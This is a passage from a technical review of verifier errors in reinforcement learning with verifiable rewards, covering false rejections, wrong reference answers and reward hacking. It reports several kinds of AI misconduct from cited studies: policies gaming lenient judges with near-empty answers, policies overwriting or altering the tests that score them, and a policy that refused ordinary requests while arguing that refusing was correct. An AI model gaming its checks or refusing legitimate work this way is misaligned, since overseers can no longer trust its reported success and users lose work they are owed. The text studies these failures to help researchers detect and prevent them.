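| 30% | 94% | 73% | 23% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% | 10% |

False rejection does the most harm on hard questions, because usually only one answer in a group of sampled answers is right, and rejecting it removes the whole training signal. On an easier question, the verifier will probably accept another right answer in the same group. Verifiers without a reference answer can make this worse by rejecting right answers more often on hard questions, as GPT-4o did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

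On very easy questions, false rejection adds noise instead. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups contain only right answers, and a correct verifier would not change the policy based on those groups. A verifier that rejects half of right answers at random gives nearly all of these groups mixed rewards, so the policy moves toward some right answers and away from others for no reason.

Sampling more answers can make up for the lost groups, but it takes much more compute. At 10% accuracy, the policy has to sample about 16 answers per question instead of eight to bring the share of groups without a reward back down to 44%.

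Xu, Li and colleagues observed the same loss when they trained two Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight answers per question. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers in 50% of groups, but only 35% of groups had no right answer according to the language models' labels. The policy therefore learned nothing from 15% of its groups even though they contained right answers. The gap narrowed later, but by the end of training about half of the questions had produced at least one false rejection.

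The verifier probably rejected right answers to these questions more often than average, because the researchers had chosen questions with low pass rates. A question can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because the verifier keeps rejecting right answers to it. A developer who uses the same verifier to select hard questions and to train on them will tend to collect questions whose right answers it rejects.

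### A theoretical argument

Xu, Li and colleagues also try to prove that false rejection slows learning. They measure how far each training step moves the probabilities of the policy's answers, using the KL divergence between the policy before and after the step. Under their theorem, the policy moves further at every step with correct rewards than with false rejections, provided that its success rate with correct rewards rises at every step but never doubles.

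The theorem is weaker support than the experiments, because the distance a policy moves isn't the same as its progress. A policy can move a long way toward wrong answers. The formulas behind the proof also give the opposite result for the first step of a weak policy, where the distance is

log[p × exp(√((1 − p)/p) / β) + (1 − p) × exp(−√(p/(1 − p)) / β)]

Here p is the share of answers the verifier accepts, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With β = 10, the policy's distance from its starting point is 0.0055 when the verifier accepts 10% of answers and 0.0058 when false rejections reduce this to 5%. The distance grows slightly because GRPO gives rarer rewards a larger advantage. The formula assumes very large groups, which always contain some accepted answers, so it leaves out the groups with no reward, where most of the damage occurs.

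### Errors that cluster by question

The calculation with eight answers assumed that the verifier rejects each right answer independently. But Xin's second audit covered 24,998 groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. With that correlation, eight answers provide about as much information about the verifier's error rate as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges.

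False rejections leave more groups without any reward when they are clustered on certain questions. Suppose a verifier rejects every right answer to half of the questions and none to the other half. If the policy is equally accurate on both halves, the false rejection rate is 50%. At 10% accuracy, 72% of groups of eight answers receive no reward, compared with 66% if the same rate of errors were independent. With groups of 16, the第 figures fall to 59% and 44%. The clustered figure falls less because extra samples don't help on questions where the verifier rejects every right answer.

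False rejections that cluster on the same question prevent some harmful updates. If a group has four right answers and the verifier rejects two, training discourages those two. If the verifier rejects all four, the policy doesn't change. This is less harmful in a single step, but when the form of the reference answer causes the rejections, the policy may never learn from that question.

Spaces and punctuation caused most of Math-Verify's failures in Xin's first audit. In the second, errors had a correlation of only 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces, compared with 0.47 for fractions and 0.66 for intervals and ordered pairs. A policy can stop adding a space after its answer, but the question determines whether the answer is an interval. The most common errors in an audit may therefore be easier for a policy to avoid than rarer ones.

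The size of the clustering is uncertain because Xin calculated these correlations without human labels for every answer, and question difficulty may explain part of them.

### What rechecking recovered

Xu, Li and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It can reverse a rejection but not an acceptance. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV increased the time per training step by about 6%.

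| Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | +2.64 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers assembled because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. The average gain on the other three tests is 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain is 2.8 points overall and 1.6 points without HardVerify-Math.

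The training problems had also all produced false rejections before, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. The scoring may have distorted the results too, because language models scored HardVerify-Math while Prime Verifier scored the other tests. A policy trained with TinyV may have learned to write answers that language models accept, which would inflate its score on HardVerify-Math. It may also have learned forms that Prime Verifier rejects, which would hide real gains on the other tests. Scoring all the answers by hand would show whether either happened.

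Developers can avoid many false rejections by training a model only on questions with simple numerical answers, but this can lower its scores on some benchmarks. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions with Prime Verifier, it scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, below both models in the table. It also scored lower on AMC, at 38.55%, and about the same on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead, the simple questions again produced the worst HardVerify-Math score of the three runs but the best AMC score, so only the loss on HardVerify-Math was consistent.

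### Learning the accepted format

When a verifier rejects many right answers, a model trained on its verdicts can earn more reward without getting more answers right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but the verifier rejects 40% of those right answers because it can't find or read them. The verifier then accepts 36% of all the model's answers. If the model learns during training to put its answers where the verifier can find them, and the false rejection rate falls to 5%, the verifier accepts 57%, a rise of 21 points with no change in the model's accuracy.

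*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice science test. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a version trained with RLVR put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that looks only for a box would mark the first one wrong. With a program that recognised both forms, the trained model still scored 9.8 points higher, so the change of format can't explain all of its improvement.

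A reward for format alone can produce large gains. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account of the random-reward study, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.8 points on MATH-500 when the reward checked only for a boxed answer, compared with 24.6 points with correct rewards. The format reward may also have encouraged a style in which this model solves more problems, so formatting itself may not account for four fifths of the gain from ordinary training. Still, researchers need a run with only a format reward before they can attribute gains to better reasoning.

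Measuring the untrained model better can also shrink the gain. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the starting scores in several RLVR papers with standard evaluations of the same models. The papers' scores were much lower, partly because of their prompts and answer extraction methods. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured untrained model.

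*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examined the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during training on grade-school mathematics. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these activations, detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training. Another probe could distinguish early from late versions of the model at the final answer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but was near chance on the reasoning steps. These results would fit with training mainly changing how the model states its answers. However, the study covers only one small model, and the change at the final answer might reflect greater confidence instead of a new format.

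Learning a format can be useful, since users may want answers in a consistent form. But developers may mistake it for better reasoning, or stop training because the score has risen.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer causes both errors, because the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 but the reference is 15, and the policy answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 30% and something else in the rest. On this question the false rejection rate is 100%, and the false acceptance rate is 50% because half of the wrong answers are 15. J is therefore −0.5, and training moves the policy from 12 toward 15. If the policy never answered 15, it would receive no reward on this question and learn nothing from it.

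The most harmful wrong references are therefore likely to be mistakes that the policy already makes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such references with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started with a dataset from the random-reward study. Its reference answers were supposed to be wrong answers from the same model, but eight of the 20 they sampled were correct.

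They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, ran a program to compare the supposedly wrong reference answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 check for equivalent answers the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the dataset, or about 2,500 problems, and left 12,769. Some problems had several valid answers but only one recorded. In other cases, the program that built the dataset had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. The earlier researchers had thus treated a verifier's false rejections as proof that the answers were wrong.

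Training on the remaining references lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, compared with training on correct references. The policy received about 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong references as it would have from correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy's responses became shorter, and with several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model did.

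This weakens the claim that a model can learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Interconnects reported a gap of only 3.4 points between the two on MATH-500, compared with 9.0 after Zhu and Kang removed the right answers that were mixed in with the wrong ones. Other differences between the studies may explain part of that increase. But training on the truly wrong references did no better than rewarding the model for putting a box around its answer, which suggests that the remaining improvement had little to do with learning correct mathematics.

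This result is compatible with some findings of robustness. Lv and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, which doesn't consistently reward the same mistake, so their model's tolerance of many errors doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang. The damage also depends on how many references are wrong. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% were wrong, which is too small to call "destructive", and 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

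References that matched none of the model's usual mistakes did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is harder to explain, because few answers should match a random number and most groups should therefore have provided no signal. One possible explanation is that GRPO strongly reinforces the rare lucky match. In a group of 16, a lone accepted answer has an advantage of +3.87, however poor the reasoning that led to it.

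Wrong references are common outside such experiments. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%) of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on a separately corrected test. A better program for comparing answers could not have prevented this loss, because it would have used the same wrong references.

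## Reward hacking of lenient verifiers

A wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake on one question. A lenient verifier can do more damage if it accepts the same kind of wrong answer on many questions, because the policy can then earn reward on almost every question by giving that kind of answer. Several language models that scored well as verifiers on fixed test sets have failed this way in training, but some lenient verifiers have done little measurable harm.

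### How a rare false acceptance becomes common

Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a group and rejects the rest, the policy becomes more likely to write similar answers. If 1% of the policy's answers contain the trigger that causes false acceptance, about 8% of groups of eight include at least one such answer. That share rises to 57% if 10% of answers contain it. Training therefore reinforces the trigger more as it spreads, until the verifier accepts nearly everything and the policy has no signal left to learn from.

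The same loop also reinforces right answers. When a group contains a right answer and an accepted wrong one, both get the same advantage, and which one becomes dominant depends partly on which was more common at the start. The table shows how a very simple policy changes during training. The policy can give three answers to one question: a right one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and a wrong one that it rejects. It has one adjustable score for each answer, and the groups are very large.

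| Stage of training | Right (oracle reward) | Wrong but accepted | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Early | 13% | 58% | 71% |
| Late | 8% | 88% | 96% |
| Later still | 5% | 93% | 98% |

The oracle reward rises at first because the policy is moving away from rejected answers. It then falls as the accepted wrong answer replaces the right one, while the verifier reward keeps rising. If the two starting shares are swapped, the right answer replaces the accepted wrong one instead. Real policies share parameters across questions and can find new triggers, so this example only illustrates the mechanism. But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that verifier reward also rose while correctness fell in a language model.

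### Telling hacking from improvement

The verifier reward rises both when a policy improves and when it hacks the verifier. Researchers tell the two apart by estimating the oracle reward with a more reliable check.

The verifier reward equals the false acceptance rate plus J times the policy's accuracy. If the verifier's error rates stay fixed and J is positive, the verifier reward and the oracle reward must therefore rise and fall together. If the verifier reward rises while the oracle reward falls, the error rates must have changed.

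The size of the gap between the verifier's score and the oracle's is harder to interpret because it depends on the policy's accuracy. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones scores the policy 16 points above the oracle when the policy is right 20% of the time, but only 4 points above when it is right 80% of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the divergence between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove this divergence. That is correct if the bias adds a constant to every score, but a verifier with fixed error rates produces a gap that changes with accuracy. If a lenient verifier has few false rejections, the gap should shrink as the policy improves, so a widening gap is a sign of possible hacking.

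When the verifier reward rises while the oracle reward stays flat, the policy may be hacking the verifier or only learning a format that the verifier can parse. The verifier reward climbs above the oracle reward if the policy is hacking, but starts below it and catches up if the policy is only learning the format.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the risk of oracle mistakes by using a task where a program can check the policy's reasoning exactly. Training with the exact check for 150 steps raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.871. With a degraded verifier that was too lenient about one part of the task, the verifier reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Training with a language model judge raised the true reward to 0.865, almost as much as the exact check did, so training against a language model doesn't always lead to hacking.

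### A verifier that passed the fixed test

Huang and colleagues compared verifiers on a fixed set of answers before using them in training. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, these labels agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

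The rule-based verifiers accepted almost no wrong answers, but they rejected correct answers more often when a stronger model had written them. The researchers then tested language models on the answers that one rule-based verifier had rejected, because a hybrid verifier uses the language model only for those.

They also trained their own verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by fine-tuning a small reasoning model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. Both gains suggested that the new verifier would be better for training.

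The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a hybrid verifier. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, which gave an oracle reward. With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the verifier and oracle rewards stayed close until about step 450. Then the verifier reward surged, the oracle reward fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with almost no content. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly in the same way.

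The same verifier failed on two other training sets. The table gives each run's best score. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training questions | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Rules and general-verifier | Step at which R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B failed |
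|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 | 200 |

The best scores come from before the collapse, so they don't reflect the full damage. On DeepscaleR, the best checkpoint scored slightly higher than training with rules alone. But training on the same questions with the original small model as the verifier, before it was fine-tuned, reached 57.3. The fine-tuning therefore improved the verifier on fixed answers but made it worse for training.

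There was almost no sign of reward hacking in the fixed test results. On the DeepscaleR questions, the hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier accepted 97.3% of correct answers, and 98.3% of the answers it accepted were correct. With the original model, the figures were 96.8% and 98.6%.

Testing is likely to miss a trigger (text that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer) if it is rare in ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains the trigger. A test set of 2,000 answers will probably contain none, and the verifier's measured error rates will hardly change even if it always accepts the trigger. Training involves many more answers. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 at each step, or about 3.7 million in 450 steps. The policy would have produced the trigger about 370 times in those samples, even without reinforcement.

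A hybrid verifier does not protect against triggers that fool the language model. Every answer that the rules reject, including every answer with the trigger, goes to the language model, which can overturn the rejection. The hybrid therefore accepts every wrong answer that the language model would accept on its own, except where the model's verdict on the same answer varies between runs.

### Whether discriminative verifiers are safer

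Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepscaleR training with xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing reasoning. The verifier and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose to 21.7% by the end of training, compared with a best score of 20.4% in the other DeepscaleR runs.

The researchers suggest that generative verifiers are easier to exploit because an answer can influence the reasoning that comes before the verdict. They also suggest that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant text. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate them, because xVerify-3B is also twice the size of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and had higher precision on the fixed answers (90% versus 73%).

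The general-verifier runs are also evidence against relying on this distinction alone. That verifier is generative and fine-tuned, and artificial attacks fooled it fairly often, but Huang and colleagues found no sign of hacking when they trained with it. A better comparison would be to fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same labels, one to give a verdict directly and the other to reason first, and then train several policies with each.

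Policies can also exploit rule-based verifiers that check too little. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the verifier checked only whether the policy's output gave the right labels for the examples. Trained models often listed the labels without finding a rule, and the verifier and oracle rewards began to diverge at about step 250.

### Two judges of Python programs

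Plesner and colleagues used two judges to train Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems, and the results may be another example of hacking. The table shows both the best and final scores for each run.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

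The policy started at 0.487, so training with the smaller judge produced at most about half the improvement that training with real tests did. The policy's score on real tests peaked at step 39 of that run, then fell while the reward from the judge rose.

Plesner and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't establish it. They ran each judge once. They measured the judge's reward on the training problems and the real test score on separate validation problems, so the policy may have improved only on the training problems. They also recovered too few records to determine exactly how each run treated badly formatted programs.

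In another run from the same study, Llama 3.1 8B trained with real tests, and its average score peaked at 0.658 before falling to 0.505. A policy can therefore get worse after an early peak even without verifier errors, although Qwen3 8B lost only 1.6 points with real tests.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so false rejection is unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller judge had lower precision, but precision also falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs. Having both judges score the same saved programs from each stage of both runs would separate judge quality from policy quality.

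### Rubrics and ordinary leniency

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy can hack a judge by learning to elicit the judge's ordinary mistakes more often, even without a single trick that works everywhere.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of rubric items that a judge credited. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three frontier models from different developers served as the reference, and credit for an item counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

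One measure, calculated every 25 steps, was the share of wrong credits among the items the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in medicine under the weak judge.

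These percentages are the share of new credits that are wrong, not false acceptance rates, and they can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. If a policy gains 61 deserved credits and 39 wrong ones in one period, 39% of its new credits are wrong. If it later gains 21 deserved credits and another 39 wrong ones, the share is 65%. Part of the increase may therefore have occurred because the policy had run out of easy improvements.

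On fixed responses in medicine, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts were wrong credits, 6.8% were wrong refusals, and 82.9% agreed with the panel. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls the first two rates. Converting them into false acceptance and false rejection rates requires knowing how many items the responses satisfied, and a d′ or c calculated directly from these shares is incorrect.

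Other results show that the policy did get worse. The weak judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The judge's wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: responses that met only part of an item, responses that implied something the item required them to state, and responses that mentioned a related but different point. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for the strong judge, which made about a seventh as many mistakes. The policy seems to have caused more errors of these kinds without discovering a new one.

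Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. If the policy has learned to meet the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities should be close. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

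A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Gupta and Joshi report that even when a model was trained with the strong judge, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many of the strong judge's individual verdicts were correct, so counting false acceptances against the rubric would not reveal the decline.

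### When the policy fools the oracle as well

If the oracle is also a language model, a rising oracle reward doesn't prove that the policy has improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as writing an essay, for which no program can check the response. They used gpt-oss-120b as the oracle, trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, and then used these judges to train three policies.

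Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it, so that the policy's score from that judge approached the maximum while its score from the oracle fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak oracle score and delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. When judges reasoned before scoring, the result depended on how they had learned to reason. The table compares four judges by their agreement with the oracle on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect.

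| Training judge | Agreement with the oracle | Oracle's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the oracle | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on the oracle's scores | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on the oracle's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Kept rising |

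Training with the judge that had the lowest agreement produced the policies that the oracle scored highest, which is further evidence that a fixed test poorly predicts how well a judge will work in training. At first sight, this result also suggests that reasoning judges solve the problem.

But when Liu and colleagues read the responses from the best-scoring policy, they found that it was no longer doing the tasks. In all of the roughly 100 responses they checked, it declined an ordinary request and then argued that declining was correct. Scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy learned this strategy late.

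The oracle still gave these responses high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to address the problem. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which compares two models' responses in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative writing part, the Llama-3.1-8B policy scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark.

A likely explanation is that the judge had learned the oracle's mistakes along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited the judge would also exploit the oracle. This would be another case of models sharing mistakes, and it fits the finding that judges trained only on the oracle's scores led to ordinary hacking. It doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 made the same mistake, though OpenAI developed both models and they may have similar weaknesses.

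An oracle should therefore come from a different source than the training judge, and people should read some of the highest-scoring responses. Huang and colleagues' oracle was less exposed to this problem because GPT-4o could compare responses with a reference answer.

### Wrong programs that earned reward and did little harm

A verifier can accept many wrong answers without the model learning to exploit its errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this using errors already present in a widely used set of programming tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

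Each MBPP problem has about three original tests. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 per problem, which catch many wrong programs that pass the originals. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, with five runs for each.

The policy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the comparison policy. When both were scored with extra tests on 292 other problems, it did only 0.20 points worse. The upper 95% confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

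About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share stayed flat during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 failing programs and found that 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, for example because they used invalid inputs or rejected correct code. The original tests were therefore lenient, but less so than the 15% failure rate suggests.

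These errors seem to have been harmless partly because they were mostly mistakes the model already made before training. On 9 of the 11 problems with persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. Because the tests accepted these mistakes, training didn't correct them, but it didn't teach the policy a new strategy either.

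The errors were also specific to particular problems. On problems with known gaps in their tests, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Writing a program that passes three weak tests for one problem doesn't help with a different problem. Even on the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so training had not converged on a single solution.

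Most problems also offered plenty of reward for correct programs. When a correct program and an incorrect one in the same group both pass, they have the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the incorrect one. On problems with no known gaps, 98.8% of groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program. On problems where every passing program from the untrained model had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% did. If such problems had made up most of the training set, the result might have been different.

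Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then ran both for 800 steps. The share of wrong programs didn't grow in either. The test could have detected a fairly small increase for the DeepSeek model, but it would probably have missed a four-point rise for the Llama model.

The 0.20-point result on other problems is less reassuring than it appears, because training improved the policies' scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and nearly half of that gain. Zhang limits the conclusion to short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

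### When a policy exploits an error

Together, these experiments suggest that a policy exploits a verifier's false acceptances when it can produce the outputs that trigger them, the verifier reliably rewards those outputs, and the policy rarely earns reward for correct answers.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why their policy never exploited the original small verifier, even though artificial attacks often fooled it. Earlier training can supply the missing behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies could overwrite the tests that scored them. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In a related experiment, six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement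 learning.

Stronger policies can produce more kinds of answers, so they may find verifier errors that weaker ones miss. A verifier that was safe with one policy may therefore not be safe with a stronger one. Most of the evidence comes from small policies, and Gupta and Joshi note that these rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of several published weaknesses a policy exploits when it trains with a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

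The trigger also has to earn more reward than ordinary answers do, which probably explains why a planted trigger that worked only half the time didn't become dominant in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The same trigger would still increase reward for a policy that earns it on only 10% of its ordinary answers.

A trigger that works across many questions gets more reinforcement than one that works on a few. This is probably why Zhang's errors, which were specific to single problems, did less harm than those of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Removing a few errors that share a trigger may therefore help more than removing many unrelated ones.

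Policies become more likely to hack a verifier when they rarely earn reward honestly, even if the verifier doesn't change. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies could alter the program that evaluated them. Their first attempts to alter it failed, and they went back to solving the problems. They later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

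Useful reward for correct answers can also become scarce late in training, even if it was plentiful at first. Suppose a policy answers the easy half of the questions correctly 95% of the time and the hard half only 1% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy samples eight answers per question, about 32% of the groups on easy questions have mixed verdicts, compared with 39% on hard questions. Only groups with mixed verdicts still affect the policy, so more than half of its training signal comes from hard questions, where five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

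This might be one reason why hacking often began only after hundreds of steps, though a rare trigger also takes time to spread. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding new questions that the policy can solve about half the time, just before hacking usually begins. If hacking begins mainly because the policy has little reward left to gain from honest answers, the new questions should delay or prevent it.

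## Choosing which error to risk and correcting for it

A developer can often make a verifier stricter by raising a cutoff, tightening a prompt or requiring several judges to agree. The usual argument for strictness is that a false rejection only withholds a reward, while a false acceptance rewards a mistake, which training then makes more common. By this reasoning, it is worth rejecting many right answers to avoid accepting a few wrong ones. The argument is strong when the policy can learn to cause false acceptances, but each of its premises has exceptions.

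### Testing the argument for harshness

When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, a false rejection does no more than withhold a reward. But if the verifier accepts another answer in the group, GRPO gives the rejected right answer a negative advantage and makes the policy less likely to repeat it. Withholding rewards can also leave the policy with too little training signal, as happened early in the training runs of Xu, Li and colleagues.

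Ding (2026), in *FAPO*, found that right answers reached by faulty reasoning help a policy improve early in training. Rewarding them counts as false acceptance if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. The method lets the policy use these answers as shortcuts at first, then gradually shifts training toward reliable reasoning, using a generative reward model to locate the faulty steps. A verifier that was strict about reasoning from the start would lose the early gains. This finding doesn't extend to wrong answers.

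Rewarding wrong answers makes them more common only under some conditions. Xu and colleagues used public unit tests as the verifier on TACO, a collection of programming problems, and 64.5% of the programs that the tests accepted from the untrained Qwen3-4B were wrong. GRPO training on these verdicts still raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 13.6% to 15.9%. However, models trained this way on two other collections solved slightly fewer TACO problems than the untrained model, so the gain may be specific to the training problems.

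If errors are random, the policy has no trigger to learn, and a percentage point of either error lowers J by the same amount. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then makes false rejections less harmful for a weak policy and more harmful for a strong one. A harsh verifier therefore mainly protects against exploitable errors. That protection justifies a high false rejection rate if the policy can produce a trigger that works on many questions, but a much lower one if the wrong answers that the verifier accepts have nothing in common.

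### What DeepSeek and Qwen chose

DeepSeek accepted the risk of false rejection. According to its report on DeepSeek-R1, the developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy may hack them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes extra resources. They instead used rules to check mathematics and tests to check code. They used reward models for general requests that no rule could judge, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them could lead to hacking.

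Alibaba's Qwen team accepted more risk of false acceptance. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team used rules in the reasoning stage, but in a later stage for general tasks it also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare responses with reference answers, because rules alone can reject correct responses in unexpected formats.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty responses in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so a reference answer alone was not enough protection. This doesn't establish that Qwen3 exploited its judge, because the tests used a different prompt and different questions, and a policy may never try an empty response.

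The two developers differed less than their stated reasons suggest. Both used rules where a program could check the answer and models where nothing else would work. Their disagreement is about questions whose reference answer can be written in many ways. Gupta and Joshi consider DeepSeek's choice sound, but add that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false acceptances. Neither developer's report gives its verifiers' error rates on the policy's answers, so outsiders can't tell how much harm either choice did.

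### Learning only from rejections

In November 2026, researchers at Nanyang Technological University and the model developer Skywork AI proposed a different response to leniency, which is to keep the lenient verifier but ignore its acceptances. The method of Xu and colleagues, negative-only policy optimization, suits checks that test a necessary condition. A program that fails a valid unit test is certainly wrong, whereas one that passes may still be wrong. Training therefore makes rejected answers less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The penalty for a rejected answer is

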